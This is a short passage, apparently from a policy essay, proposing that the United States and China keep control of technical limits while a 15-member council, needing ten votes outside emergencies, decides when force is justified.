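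As a compromise, the United States and China could keep control of the technical limits, which may have to change within days, while a larger council of 15 members decided when force was justified. Except in emergencies, an attacker might need the support of ten members. The vote would take time and would not replace Security Council authorization, but it would show that governments other than the two superpowers had examined the evidence and found it convincing. The United States and China might still reject this arrangement, since the council could vote against them.
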